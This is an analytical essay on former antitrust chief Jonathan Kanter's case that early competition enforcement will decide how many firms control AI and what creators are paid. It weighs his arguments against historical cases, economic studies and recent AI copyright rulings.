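# Jonathan Kanter's argument that antitrust enforcement shapes how AI develops

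## Who Jonathan Kanter is and what antitrust law can do about AI

Jonathan Kanter is an American lawyer who led the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, which enforces federal competition law, from November 2021 to December 2024. He argues that enforcing that law while AI markets are still forming helps determine whether many firms can build AI or a few control it. He also argues that, without competition, AI companies could underpay the writers, artists and other people whose work they use.

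Kanter earned his law degree at Washington University in St. Louis in 1998 and began as a competition lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Division. He left for private practice in 2000, became a partner at two large firms, and founded his own in 2020. His clients included Microsoft and the review site Yelp.

After the Senate confirmed Kanter in November 2021, by 68 votes to 29, Google asked the Justice Department to keep him off its cases, citing his past criticism of the company and his work for its competitors. The department reportedly barred him from Google matters while it considered the request, and cleared him in January 2023. Google is one of the largest AI developers, so some of what Kanter says about AI concerns a company he had opposed for years.

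Kanter now teaches at WashU Law, whose *Jonathan Kanter* page lists him as a Distinguished Teaching Professor and a contributor to the business channel CNBC. Harry Walker Agency's *Jonathan Kanter*, a speakers' bureau profile, also lists a professorship of technology policy at Carnegie Mellon University and offers his talks on AI and competition to corporate boards.

### The Sherman and Clayton Acts

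Three provisions do most of the work in American antitrust law, and all of them are more than a century old.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between separate firms that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as rivals fixing prices, as illegal regardless of the justification. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Firms can use software to carry out such agreements. In August 2024 the Division sued RealPage, which sells landlords software that recommends rents, alleging that its algorithm reduced competition among landlords. A month later, in *Remarks at the 2024 Georgetown Law Global Antitrust Enforcement Symposium*, Kanter warned that companies "cannot hide behind an algorithm", and he included AI in that warning.

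Section 1 can also apply to agreements whose motives many people would applaud. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they can slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They would hardly need one if the law let rivals agree on how fast to work. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then the Division's acting head, wanted American AI companies to lead the world without breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

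Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolization, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. The enforcer has to prove both that the firm has monopoly power in a defined market and that it used exclusionary conduct to get or keep that power. A company does not break this law merely by being large, charging high prices, or winning nearly a whole market because customers prefer its product. Defining the market is difficult when the product is free, as many chatbots are, but Kanter was encouraged that the court did so in its 2024 ruling against Google's search business.

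A harder question for AI is whether a firm that controls something its rivals need must share it. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist has no duty to help its competitors, with narrow exceptions. At Georgetown, Kanter complained that defendants had read *Trinko* so broadly that it gave them near immunity, and he pointed to three federal appeals courts that had rejected such a broad reading. The Tenth Circuit distinguished refusing to deal with a rival from refusing to deal with a customer. The Seventh distinguished an outright refusal to deal from a refusal to deal unless the other firm meets some condition. The Fourth, in August 2024, asked whether the refusal had an anticompetitive purpose.

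This is an enforcer's reading of the cases, but it suggests where Section 2 might be effective. The rulings would help a plaintiff against a cloud company that supplied an AI developer only if the developer bought nothing from competing clouds. They would help much less against a company that refuses to share its own chips or data.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be" substantially to lessen competition, so a court can block a deal based on a forecast, before the deal has harmed anyone. That makes Section 7 the natural tool for an enforcer who wants to act early, but much depends on whether the forecast is accurate. In January 2024 the Division persuaded a court to block JetBlue's purchase of the budget airline Spirit because travelers would lose a low-fare competitor. Spirit stopped flying in May 2026 anyway, so blocking the merger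 did not preserve it as a competitor, though nobody can say for certain how travelers would have fared under the merger.

AI companies often invest in one another or sign partnerships instead of merging. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC throughout Kanter's tenure, said her agency was examining such deals partly to make sure companies were not using them to avoid merger review. She was speaking with Kanter at a University of Chicago conference, and ProMarket's *Dinner Keynote with Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan* (2024) transcribes their conversation.

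Under any of these provisions, the Division must prove a violation in court before a judge will order a remedy, such as a break-up or a ban on certain contracts. In Chicago, Kanter distinguished why people should worry about concentrated markets from whether a particular company has broken the law, and said that people often confuse the two questions. In his *Farewell Address* of December 2024, he said expert witnesses could cost up to $30 million for a single case. The Division's annual budget was a little over $300 million.

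Antitrust law may not be able to address some problems at all. Khan called competition law one set of tools among several, and pointed to older rules that required railroads and telecommunications companies to carry everyone's traffic on equal terms. These rules apply to a firm whether or not it has done anything wrong. Kanter was less drawn to them. In his farewell address, he sided with Robert Jackson, who ran the Division in the 1930s and thought it better to regulate competition than monopolies.

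### The layers of the AI industry

Enforcers tend to describe the AI industry as a stack of four layers, and the Department of Justice's *Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered all of them. The bottom layer is chips, the specialized processors, many of them from Nvidia, that perform the calculations. The second is the cloud, where companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out data centers full of those chips. The third is foundation models, large AI models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude that are trained on broad data and serve as the base for many products. The top layer is applications, which range from chatbots to software that helps doctors read scans.

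Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, and some companies operate in several. Google designs chips, rents out cloud computing, trains models and sells applications, so a start-up may rent computers from a company it competes with.

A choke point is an input or channel that rivals need and few firms control. Khan told the Chicago audience that some choke points in AI may arise for "organic" reasons and others through conduct that the antitrust laws cover. She added that even a firm that gained control of one lawfully can get into legal trouble if it uses that position to extend or protect a monopoly. The stack diagram can therefore help an enforcer decide where to look, for example by showing that three companies dominate cloud computing, but a case would require much more evidence.

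In Chicago, Kanter emphasized data. Many AI systems depend on data sets that a few companies gathered in earlier digital markets, and he thought newcomers without such data might never reach the scale needed to compete.

Two terms from economics recur in his speeches. A network effect exists when a product, such as the telephone, becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Monopsony is a dominant buyer's power to pay suppliers less than competing buyers would. In his *Keynote at Open Markets Institute's "Fixing the Information Crisis"*, Kanter described the AI version of monopsony as "a dominant buyer for all of the world's ideas".

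Network effects apply less obviously to foundation models. A chatbot does not become more useful to one person just because a neighbor signs up. The effect would have to be indirect, for instance if the company trains its model on users' conversations to improve it, or if outside developers build mainly for the most popular model.

### The consumer welfare standard and the New Brandeis movement

Since the 1980s, American enforcers and courts have mostly judged mergers and business conduct by whether they leave consumers worse off, a test called the consumer welfare standard. In practice, the main evidence is whether prices rise. The idea came from the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers around the University of Chicago who thought earlier enforcement had protected inefficient firms at their customers' expense. Defenders value the standard because it gives judges something to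 measure, and many defenders also count losses of quality and innovation as harm.

Kanter attacked the consumer welfare standard in a lecture to New York lawyers on 18 May 2022. "Consumer welfare is a catch phrase, not a standard," he said (Above the Law, 2022). Koenig (2022), in *Consumer Welfare A 'Catchphrase,' DOJ Antitrust Chief Says*, reported that he complained that the standard was full of blind spots and too concerned with wealth at the expense of "economic liberty".

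His later remarks clarify what falls into the blind spots. One example is harm to sellers, since a powerful buyer can hold down wages, or the price of a farmer's cattle, without raising prices for shoppers. Another is what he calls private regulation, the rules a dominant company imposes on everyone who depends on it, such as the terms a platform sets for small software firms. He also thinks concentrated control over information threatens democracy. In Chicago he asked people who treat greater output as the goal of antitrust what they thought of greater output that spreads disinformation.

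These views place Kanter in the New Brandeis movement, along with Khan and the legal scholar Tim Wu. The movement is named after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who saw concentrated private power as a danger to self-government as well as to buyers. Kanter treats the label lightly. When the moderator in Chicago brought up the New Brandeis school, Kanter asked whether it might be the "New Chicago school". He replied only "I agree" after Khan answered at length that enforcers apply the statutes Congress wrote and that she had learned from Brandeis to pay attention to how businesses really work.

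The disagreement matters for AI because an enforcer who looks mainly at prices will find little to object to in a free or cheap chatbot, even if the company behind it is shutting out rivals or paying too little for the writing it trains on. Kanter's approach would have enforcers examine both practices.

A 2022 case weakens his argument against the standard. While the standard was still dominant, the Division persuaded a court to block a merger of two large book publishers because authors would have earned less. Existing law could evidently already address harm to suppliers, so the dispute is partly about what enforcers choose to look for. "Economic liberty" is also much harder to measure than a price, and a judge who accepted it as the goal would still need a way to tell when a company had reduced it.

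### Kanter's remarks on AI, 2023 to 2024

Kanter spoke about AI on at least these occasions while in office:

- 11 March 2023, South by Southwest (SXSW) festival, Austin: a conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology journalist at the *New York Times*.
- Late March 2023, Washington: Kanter, in *Opening Remarks at the Second Annual Spring Enforcers Summit*, was hopeful about "the pivot to AI", provided that enforcement stayed aggressive.
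- Spring 2024, Chicago: the conversation with Khan, in which he urged enforcers to treat AI as urgent.
- 30 May 2024, Stanford: Kanter, in *Remarks at the Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, set out both of his main arguments.
- 27 June 2024, Washington: the keynote for the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, on AI and the information industries.
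- September 2024, Washington: the Georgetown speech, with its warning about algorithms.
- December 2024, Washington: the farewell address, in which he looked back on the Division's early work on AI.

The SXSW conversation took place a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kanter was recording an episode of the podcast *Hard Fork* with its hosts, Roose and Casey Newton. He said that people talk about AI as if it were a narrow category, when "these are just tools", according to PYMNTS's *DOJ's Kanter Sets His Eyes On AI* (2023). He added that the Division had hired data scientists to help it understand the technology.

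He also described Project Gretzky, which the Division used to study industries before their problems became familiar. It was named after the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who spoke of skating to where the puck is going. In the farewell address, Kanter said that the project had also examined the spread of platforms in healthcare, and that the Division had been studying AI before large language models were a subject of everyday conversation. The study did not lead to a lawsuit over foundation models during his tenure. The monopolization cases he listed in that address concerned search, smartphones, debit cards, concert tickets and housing, among other things. The housing case, against RealPage, was the closest the Division came under Kanter to testing his ideas about AI in court.

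## Why Kanter wants enforcement to come early

Kanter thinks AI markets may be more open to competition now than they will be later, and that enforcers who wait for a monopoly to form will find it much harder to undo. He spread the argument over several speeches and interviews between 2023 and 2025. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Building foundation models takes huge amounts of data and computing power, and companies that dominate older digital markets already hold much of both.
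2. Those companies have a strong motive to control AI, because it could threaten the businesses they have now.
3. Network effects and sheer scale can turn an early lead into a lasting one.
4. Competition in AI is therefore likely to shrink unless somebody intervenes.
5. Early intervention can be milder than late intervention.

Kanter concludes that enforcers should apply existing law to AI urgently.

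At Stanford, Kanter said that AI's need for data and computing power could give dominant firms "a substantial advantage". A year earlier, he had told competition officials in Washington that data had replaced oil as the power source for new industrial tools. The comparison is only partly right, because two AI companies can train on the same web page, while a barrel of oil can be used by only one refiner. Data gives a company an edge when others cannot get it, as with a search engine's records of what people clicked on. OpenAI owned neither a search engine nor a social network when it released ChatGPT, which suggests that a newcomer could do without such records, at least at first. But it depended on Microsoft for computing power and money, so computing power looks like the more serious choke point.

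The motive to control AI is plausible, but a company could act on it in two ways. A search company that fears chatbots could build a better one, which antitrust law permits, or it could use its control over phones and browsers to keep rival chatbots away from users.

Kanter used the phrase "high-water mark" to warn that competition was likely to decline. In Chicago, he said that data in the hands of a few companies "may become the high water mark for competition", according to ProMarket. In June 2024 he told the *Financial Times* that regulators worried AI was "at the high-water mark of competition, not the floor", as PYMNTS reported. He didn't say when competition would decline or by how much, so his claim is hard to disprove.

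He also told the newspaper that the beauty of intervening in real time is that "you can be less invasive". This seems right, since a company can drop an exclusive contract in a day, whereas splitting up a company that has spent ten years combining its products is a major undertaking. But enforcers know less at the start, and the International Center for Law and Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* warns that overenforcement could weaken competition.

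The law also makes early enforcement difficult. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers attempts to monopolize, but only where the firm has a dangerous probability of success. Enforcers would struggle to show that, let alone monopoly power, while several companies sell competing models. They would mostly have to challenge mergers, agreements, or a monopoly that an AI company already has in another market.

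### The lesson from search, advertising and social media

Kanter wants enforcement to come early largely because of what he saw happen in earlier digital markets. In *Remarks at the Keystone Conference on Antitrust, Regulation & the Political Economy*, delivered in Brussels in early 2023, he described how platforms, which connect groups such as app developers and phone users, tend to develop. A young platform has reason to stay open because it needs people to join. As it grows, network effects may "tip" the market toward a single firm. That firm can then buy potential competitors or make it harder for users to leave. It also sets the rules for everyone on the platform, including who appears first and who can see which data.

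After leaving office, Kanter gave a more specific account of search in *Former DOJ antitrust chief says a Google break up will benefit the internet*, an April 2025 interview with Patel for the technology site The Verge. He said that a search engine improves as it handles more queries, so Google's payments for default placement on phones also kept its rivals from getting better. He called such obstacles "manmade" because, in his view, they came from contracts rather than better technology. This may be his best evidence that an early lead can reinforce itself, although it is uncertain whether chatbots improve in the same way.

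Kanter told Patel that Google bought its way to a strong position on every side of the advertising technology market. It owned the tools that websites use to sell advertising space, the tools that advertisers use to buy it, and the exchange in between. The FTC allowed Google to buy DoubleClick, a central piece of this system, in 2007. The Antitrust Division sued in 2023 and won most of its case in 2025. The delay supports Kanter's point about timing, but the judge did not find that the DoubleClick purchase had harmed competition, so it is unclear whether an enforcer could have won a case against it in 2007.

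Late cases can also disappoint enforcers. In fall 2025 one judge declined to break up Google over search, and another rejected the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *After Google and Meta* (2026). The FTC had allowed the purchases in 2012 and 2014 and did not sue until 2020. By the time of the ruling, the judge thought Meta faced too much competition from TikTok and YouTube to count as a monopolist. Kanter could fairly say that the FTC acted too late. But TikTok became a serious competitor without help from an antitrust court, which counts against the claim that early leads last.

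### What early enforcement would involve

Kanter told the *Financial Times* that his review covered computing power, training data, cloud providers, engineers and the AI chips known as GPUs, which he called a "scarce resource". PYMNTS noted that the agencies had reportedly divided the work by then, with the Division taking Nvidia and the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI.

Engineers are on the list because a large company can take over a start-up's staff without buying the start-up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired a co-founder of Inflection AI and nearly all of its employees, and agreed to pay the company about $650 million to license its technology, according to *US, Antitrust* in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Companies had to report to the government any acquisition worth more than $119 million, and the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had arranged the deal to avoid that review.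 Kanter said that the Division would act if a deal's form was different but its substance was the same, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FTC and DOJ Divide Responsibility over AI Antitrust Oversight* (2024).

Mintz also reports that Kanter's Division was examining companies' strategies for decisions that seemed to put the effect on competitors ahead of profits. Such decisions can be a useful clue, since a company might buy up chips it does not need in order to keep them from a rival. But AI companies also lose money for years in the hope of earning it back later, which is legal. Investigators would probably need internal documents to tell which motive was at work.

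On 23 July 2024 Kanter and Khan issued a statement with the heads of the EU and British competition authorities. In *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) warned that a few companies might control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that AI developers need. They feared that large digital firms would extend their existing power into AI, for instance by controlling how AI products reach customers. They also thought that major firms could use partnerships and investments to co-opt potential competitors, though they accepted that some of these deals do no harm. They were also concerned that creators could have too little choice of buyers for their work.

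The four officials promised to use their powers before these risks became "entrenched or irreversible harms", which gave Kanter's argument for acting early the backing of three jurisdictions. But they named no companies, and Mintz's *Top Competition Enforcers in the US, EU, and UK Release Joint Statement* (2024) observed that they named no specific enforcement actions either. The statement therefore gives little idea of how much evidence they would want before acting.

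Vestager and colleagues expected more competition and innovation if AI products and their inputs were interoperable, meaning that products from different companies could work together. They promised to closely examine any claim that this would require sacrificing privacy or security. Three days later, Kanter said that the Division's AI enforcement would aim for interoperability among business models and leave room for start-ups as well as big companies (Vasant and May, 2024, *US DOJ's antitrust enforcement in AI aims to ensure interoperability*). For a business that uses AI, this might mean being able to replace one company's model with another's without rebuilding its software.

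Somebody has to check that companies follow interoperability rules, and Kanter would rather avoid long supervision. In Brussels, he argued that a break-up can remove a company's ability and incentive to shut out rivals, so enforcers may not need to keep monitoring its behavior. In his farewell address, he applied Project Gretzky's forward-looking approach to remedies, which he thought should protect the next generation of competitors. He told Patel that the Google remedies should be designed for a web built around AI, because Google would probably sell advertising beside its AI products using much the same infrastructure. The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call with Jonathan Kanter on The Ticketmaster–Live Nation Lawsuit* (2026) records him discussing in February 2026 whether it was viable to separate the concert company Live Nation from its ticketing business.

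Kanter told Patel that regulators could "put some lines on the road" if a competitive market still left problems with safety, privacy or security. But he wanted competition to come first, because he thought other measures would not work without it. This reflects his preference for regulating competition over regulating monopolies. It leaves open what to do about a danger that arises while the market is still competitive.

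### Competition at home and abroad

Kanter rejected the common objection that the United States needs very large AI companies to stay ahead of China. He called it a myth that less competition at home helps the country compete abroad. He argued that the United States does best when new companies can grow, and that it need not tolerate a dominant American firm's anticompetitive behavior toward a small one. He pointed out that seven firms accounted for 57% of the S&P 500's rise over two years, which he saw as a sign of dependence on a few companies. Because that figure measures only stock gains, it does not show whether those firms would have been weaker abroad if they had faced more competition at home.

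Kanter's successor, Gail Slater, took the same side under a Republican president. In September 2025 she argued that antitrust enforcement had helped bring about advances from semiconductors to smartphones, and that backing monopolies in the name of national security was a mistake, according to Mintz's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater's Keynote Address* (2025). Both officials relied on history that is less clear-cut than they suggest.

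### Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft

At Stanford, Kanter gave three examples of antitrust cases that had opened the way for new companies and inventions.

| Company | Dominant from about | Government sued | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Oil | 1880 | 1906 | Split into 34 companies after a 1911 Supreme Court ruling |
| AT&T | Early 20th century | 1974 | Settlement in 1982; separation from its local telephone companies in 1984 |
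| Microsoft | 1990 | 1998 | Liability partly upheld in 2001; limits on conduct, but no split |

All three companies had dominated their industries for years before the government sued, whereas Kanter described AI as a young market with several firms still competing for the lead. The cases can support his argument only if what matters is stopping an old monopolist from taking over the next market.

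Standard Oil is the weakest of the three examples for this purpose. The company refined around 90% of American oil in 1880, but its share had fallen to roughly two-thirds by 1911 as new producers grew up in Texas and elsewhere. Kanter said its successors thrived because of their rivalry. At first, though, they had the same shareholders and mostly sold in separate regions, so the rivalry took time to develop. Two of the largest, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999. Kanter conceded to Patel that pieces of the broken-up oil and telephone companies had later recombined, and said there were good questions about whether to allow it.

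The AT&T break-up is a more convincing example of antitrust enforcement changing an industry. It separated long-distance service from the local networks that every caller had to use, which gave competitors such as MCI a fairer chance. But Kanter told Patel that the Division made AT&T sell its equipment maker, Western Electric, and that push-button and cordless phones followed. In fact, AT&T kept Western Electric in the break-up, and the Bell System had offered push-button phones since 1963. Customers gained the right to attach other companies' equipment mainly through decisions of the Federal Communications Commission, the telephone regulator, beginning in 1968, so this is a poor example for someone who prefers antitrust to regulation.

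Kanter's chronology is loose too. He told Patel that antitrust matters most at "inflection points", and that the AT&T case preceded the personal computer and the Microsoft case immediately preceded the internet era and Google. The AT&T suit came before the first popular personal computers, but IBM launched its PC in August 1981, five months before AT&T settled. Google was founded in 1998, the year the government sued Microsoft, by which time millions of people were already using the web. Kanter also said a case against IBM came before the rise of the software industry. The government dropped that case in 1982, after 13 years, without winning any remedy.

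The Microsoft case is the precedent that best fits his argument. Microsoft's Windows operating system ran most personal computers, and the company feared that Netscape's web browser would become a rival platform for software. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, in part by restricting how computer makers could promote Netscape, but it overturned a trial judge's order to split the company in two. The eventual settlement required Microsoft to share technical information with other software makers and stop punishing computer makers that favored rival products.

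Kanter thinks that settlement led directly to the success of the iPod, which took off after Apple made iTunes available for Windows. The link is plausible because the settlement protected competing media players on Windows. His larger claim, that the case allowed Google to grow, is harder to establish. Microsoft controlled the dominant browser and could have tried to steer users away from Google, and the case may have discouraged it from doing so. Kanter himself said "who knows what would have happened" if Microsoft had won.

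The appeals court also rejected the government's claim that Microsoft had attempted to monopolize the browser market, because the government had not adequately defined that market or shown that barriers would keep new browsers out. The government's win concerned Microsoft's old monopoly, so the decision would be a good precedent for a case alleging that Google used its power in search to keep rival chatbots from reaching users, but not for a case against OpenAI or Anthropic over chatbots alone.

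By 2025 Kanter was mostly making the narrower argument himself. When Patel asked whether he was trying to protect OpenAI, Kanter said no. He said the aim was to go "giant by giant" and prevent companies such as Google and Amazon from using power in one market to dominate another.

### The 1956 Bell decree

The best statistical evidence for that narrower argument comes from a case that Kanter has mentioned only in passing. In 1949 the government sued AT&T and Western Electric to separate them. The companies settled in 1956. AT&T's Bell System kept both its telephone monopoly and Western Electric, its equipment maker, but it had to license all its existing patents to American companies, nearly always for free, and stay out of most other businesses.

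Martin Watzinger and three other economists studied the results in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of American patents then in force, and many had nothing to do with telephones. The economists compared each Bell patent with other companies' patents of the same age and technical field that had received as many citations before the lawsuit. They counted how often later patents by other companies cited each group, since a citation suggests an inventor built on the earlier work. Citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group in the first five years, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

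They found no such increase in telecommunications equipment. Bell still bought its equipment from Western Electric, so an outside inventor with free access to the patents had almost nobody to sell to. This may suggest that making a dominant AI company share its technology does little good if that company still controls access to customers. The comparison is limited because patents are public, while much of what makes a leading AI model valuable is secret. The decree was also another late action against an old monopolist, though it came while the computer and semiconductor industries were young.

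Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston viewed antitrust much less favorably in *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (2003). They reviewed research on landmark monopolization cases, including Standard Oil, and found little evidence that the remedies had lowered prices or otherwise helped consumers. They accepted that long-distance competition grew after the AT&T break-up, but thought regulators could have achieved this without breaking up the company. In a companion article, the economist and lawyer Jonathan Baker objected that such reviews miss violations companies never commit because they fear a lawsuit.

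The two groups may disagree partly because they looked for benefits in different places. Crandall and Winston were mainly interested in consumers of the monopolist's own products. By that measure, the 1956 decree would probably count as a failure too, because Bell kept its hold on the telephone business and the gains that Watzinger and his colleagues found were all in other industries.

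## Why Kanter says competition decides what creators are paid

Kanter's second argument about AI, which he made at Stanford and again four weeks later in his Open Markets keynote, concerns the people whose work AI companies use. AI companies build their models from writing, pictures, music and ideas that humans created. If one company dominated AI, it would also be the dominant buyer of that material and could pay little or nothing for it. Fewer people would then find it worthwhile to create.

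At Stanford, Kanter said that without competition AI companies "could exploit monopsony power on levels we have never seen before". He was warning about the future, since several companies were then competing to build models. His audience in Washington had reasons to welcome the warning. The *Guardian*'s American arm co-hosted the conference there, and Open Markets Institute's *Fixing the Information Crisis Before It's Too Late (For Democracy)* lists a panel on how to "Stop the Theft and Save Journalism".

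Journalism is Kanter's main example of what could go wrong. In the keynote, he said an average of 2.5 American newspapers closed each week in 2023, and that since 2005 the country had lost a third of its newspapers and two-thirds of its newspaper journalists. In his account, readers moved to search engines and social media, and the advertising money followed them. Newspapers came to depend on those platforms for readers, so they had little bargaining power. He thought more competition among platforms could get newspapers a better deal.

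The figures show how badly newspapers have done, but not how much of the damage came from a lack of competition. Newspapers also lost classified advertising to websites such as Craigslist, which charged little or nothing, and they would probably have lost it no matter how many search engines there were.

At Stanford, Kanter extended the argument to patients and physicians "whose health data is fed into massive AI models". It fits them less well, because patients rarely sell their records and an AI company would usually get them from a hospital or an insurer. More competition among AI companies might raise what the hospital earns without any of the money reaching the patient.

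Kanter also thinks low pay threatens free expression, because a reporter who cannot make a living will stop reporting. In Washington he added a separate worry, that a few platforms could control which ideas reach the public. More buyers for journalists' work would help with pay, but a single popular chatbot could still determine what most people read.

### A worked example of monopsony

Suppose each extra work is worth less to AI companies, with the Q-th work worth 12 − Q. Suppose also that some creators need more pay than others, and that a rate of Q per work is just enough to get creators to produce Q works. Every creator gets the same rate.

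If many companies compete, they keep bidding as long as another work is worth more to them than its creator requires. They stop where 12 − Q = Q, so they buy 6 works at 6 each.

A single buyer must raise its rate to get one more work, and it then pays the higher rate for every work it buys. Its total bill is Q × Q, so the extra cost per work is 2Q rather than Q. The company stops buying where 12 − Q = 2Q, which means it buys 4 works at 4 each. A fifth work would be worth 7 to the company, and its creator would accept 5. The company doesn't buy it because that would raise the total bill by 9, from 16 to 25.

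| | Competing buyers | Single buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works created | 6 | 4 |
| Pay per work | 6 | 4 |
| Total pay | 36 | 16 |
| Buyers' gain (value minus pay) | 18 | 24 |
| Creators' gain (pay minus the least they would accept) | 18 | 8 |

The single buyer gains 6 and creators lose 10, so society as a whole is worse off by 4. This is the harm Kanter has in mind when he says monopsony would discourage people from creating.

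The example assumes that an AI company has to buy the work. If the law allows AI companies to copy published work without a license, the price can be zero however many companies compete. Kanter allowed for this at Stanford, where he said that creators' financial incentives would come from competition between foundation models "acting in concert with the IP system", meaning intellectual property law. He was less careful in Washington, where he asked what would happen if companies took creators' ideas "without just compensation and through the exercise of monopsony power". That question combines two different problems, because a monopsonist still has to pay something to get new work, while a company that can copy freely pays nothing.

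The example also probably overstates how much creative work would disappear. Much of what AI companies train on already exists, and paying its authors less would not remove it. Most writers also earn their living from readers, publishers or employers rather than from AI companies, so their incentive to write new work depends heavily on whether AI products reduce that income.

### The Penguin Random House case

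Kanter's main legal precedent is the Division's success in 2022 in stopping Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher, from buying Simon & Schuster. The central issue was authors' advances, the money a publisher pays before a book goes on sale.

Judge Florence Pan accepted a narrow market, the American publishing rights to books expected to sell very well, which she identified by an advance of at least $250,000. The two companies together had about 49% of it. Publishers often bid against one another for these books, and an agent negotiating with only one publisher can still threaten to go elsewhere. The merger would have removed one of the strongest bidders, so Pan concluded that advances would probably fall. In his keynote, Kanter added that lower advances could mean fewer books and a narrower range of viewpoints.

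At Georgetown, Kanter said the opinion opened the way to protecting creators and workers of all kinds from consolidation. The Division could use the same reasoning against a merger of two AI companies that both pay for news articles.

The same reasoning would be hard to apply to most AI training, though. A publisher bids for exclusive rights, so it has to outbid its competitors or lose the book. An AI company can train on an article that three other companies have already licensed, so it has much less reason to outbid them. Adding more AI companies may bring an author more payments without raising the price of each one.

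The evidence would also be harder to gather. Pan could examine advances and records of who had bid for which book, but most authors have never received an offer from an AI company, so there is no price to compare with. The authors in Pan's market were also among the best paid in the country, so she did not have to decide what competition was worth to a poet or a local reporter, whose work might make no noticeable difference to a model trained on millions of documents.

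### What antitrust law can order

Kanter told the Stanford audience that the people who produce AI's inputs "must be properly compensated". No American antitrust statute requires this. A company that becomes the main buyer by making a better product may offer its suppliers low prices, just as a lawful monopolist may charge its customers high ones.

The Division can act when a buyer breaks the law to hold pay down, and Kanter gave two examples at Georgetown. It supported a McDonald's worker who sued over an agreement that stopped one of the chain's restaurants from hiring another's staff, and an appeals court let her case go ahead. It also got Koch Foods, a poultry company, to stop charging chicken farmers a penalty for switching to a competitor. Enforcers could bring similar cases if AI companies agreed to cap what they pay for news articles, or if one of them penalized publishers for dealing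 with its rivals. A court could ban either practice, which might lead to better offers for creators, but it would not set a fair price for their work.

Antitrust law can even limit creators' bargaining power. Thousands of independent authors would have more leverage if they agreed on a price, but because they are competitors, that agreement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

### Barnett's case for copyright

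Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks Kanter and his allies chose the wrong remedy. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) objects to early antitrust action against AI companies and argues that weak copyright protection is the more likely market failure. He accepts that creators may produce fewer high-quality works if AI companies can use them for free, but he wants courts or Congress to give creators firmer rights and then let them negotiate.

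Large media companies can already make their own deals with AI developers. Barnett worries about smaller copyright owners, who would spend more on negotiating or suing than they could hope to earn. He proposes collective licensing. In the early 20th century, songwriters set up ASCAP, an organization that licenses the public performance of many songs at once, so that a dance hall did not have to find every composer. Barnett notes that some licensing groups reduce the risk of collusion by letting members negotiate separately. But ASCAP has operated under an antitrust decree since 1941, so collective licensing has not removed the need for competition law.

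More competition will not raise a price of zero, a problem that Barnett's proposal addresses and Kanter's cannot solve alone. But a copyright gives its owner only the right to refuse permission, so in the worked example, creators with perfectly secure rights would still get 4 instead of 6 from a single buyer. The two proposals are more compatible than Barnett suggests, and Kanter's remark about the IP system indicates that he would accept at least part of Barnett's.

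Stronger copyright could also make AI markets less competitive, because wealthy companies can afford licenses more easily than start-ups can. Some AI developers and their supporters say that licensing everything a model needs would be impractical or ruinously expensive, though they have an interest in saying so. Kanter wants both room for new AI companies and proper pay for creators, but he did not address in either speech whether those goals might conflict.

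### Copyright rulings, settlements and licenses

American law allows some copying without permission under an exception called fair use. Judges ask, among other things, whether the copier used the work for a new purpose and whether the copying harmed the market for the original. Barnett counts 50 copyright lawsuits against AI companies by September 2025, but only a few had produced a ruling on training.

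| Case | Trial court's ruling on fair use | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* | February 2025: not fair use, because Ross built a competing product | Appeals court agreed on 29 September 2026 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | June 2025: training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but keeping pirated copies was not | $1.5 billion settlement, approved in July 2026 |
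| *Kadrey v. Meta* | June 2025: fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of market harm | Appeal pending at the end of 2025 |

Ross used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, to develop its own legal search tool. The appeal produced the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning to apply to chatbots. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision as bad for fair use.

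Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the judges treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case". Ross was competing directly with the company whose work it had used. A newspaper whose readers get their news from a chatbot could probably make a similar argument. A novelist would find it harder, unless people were reading AI-written novels instead.

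The judge in the Meta case was sympathetic to that idea. At a hearing he told Meta that it might be "obliterating" the market for an author's work, but he ruled for the company because the authors had not given enough evidence for the claim. Other authors could still win with stronger evidence.

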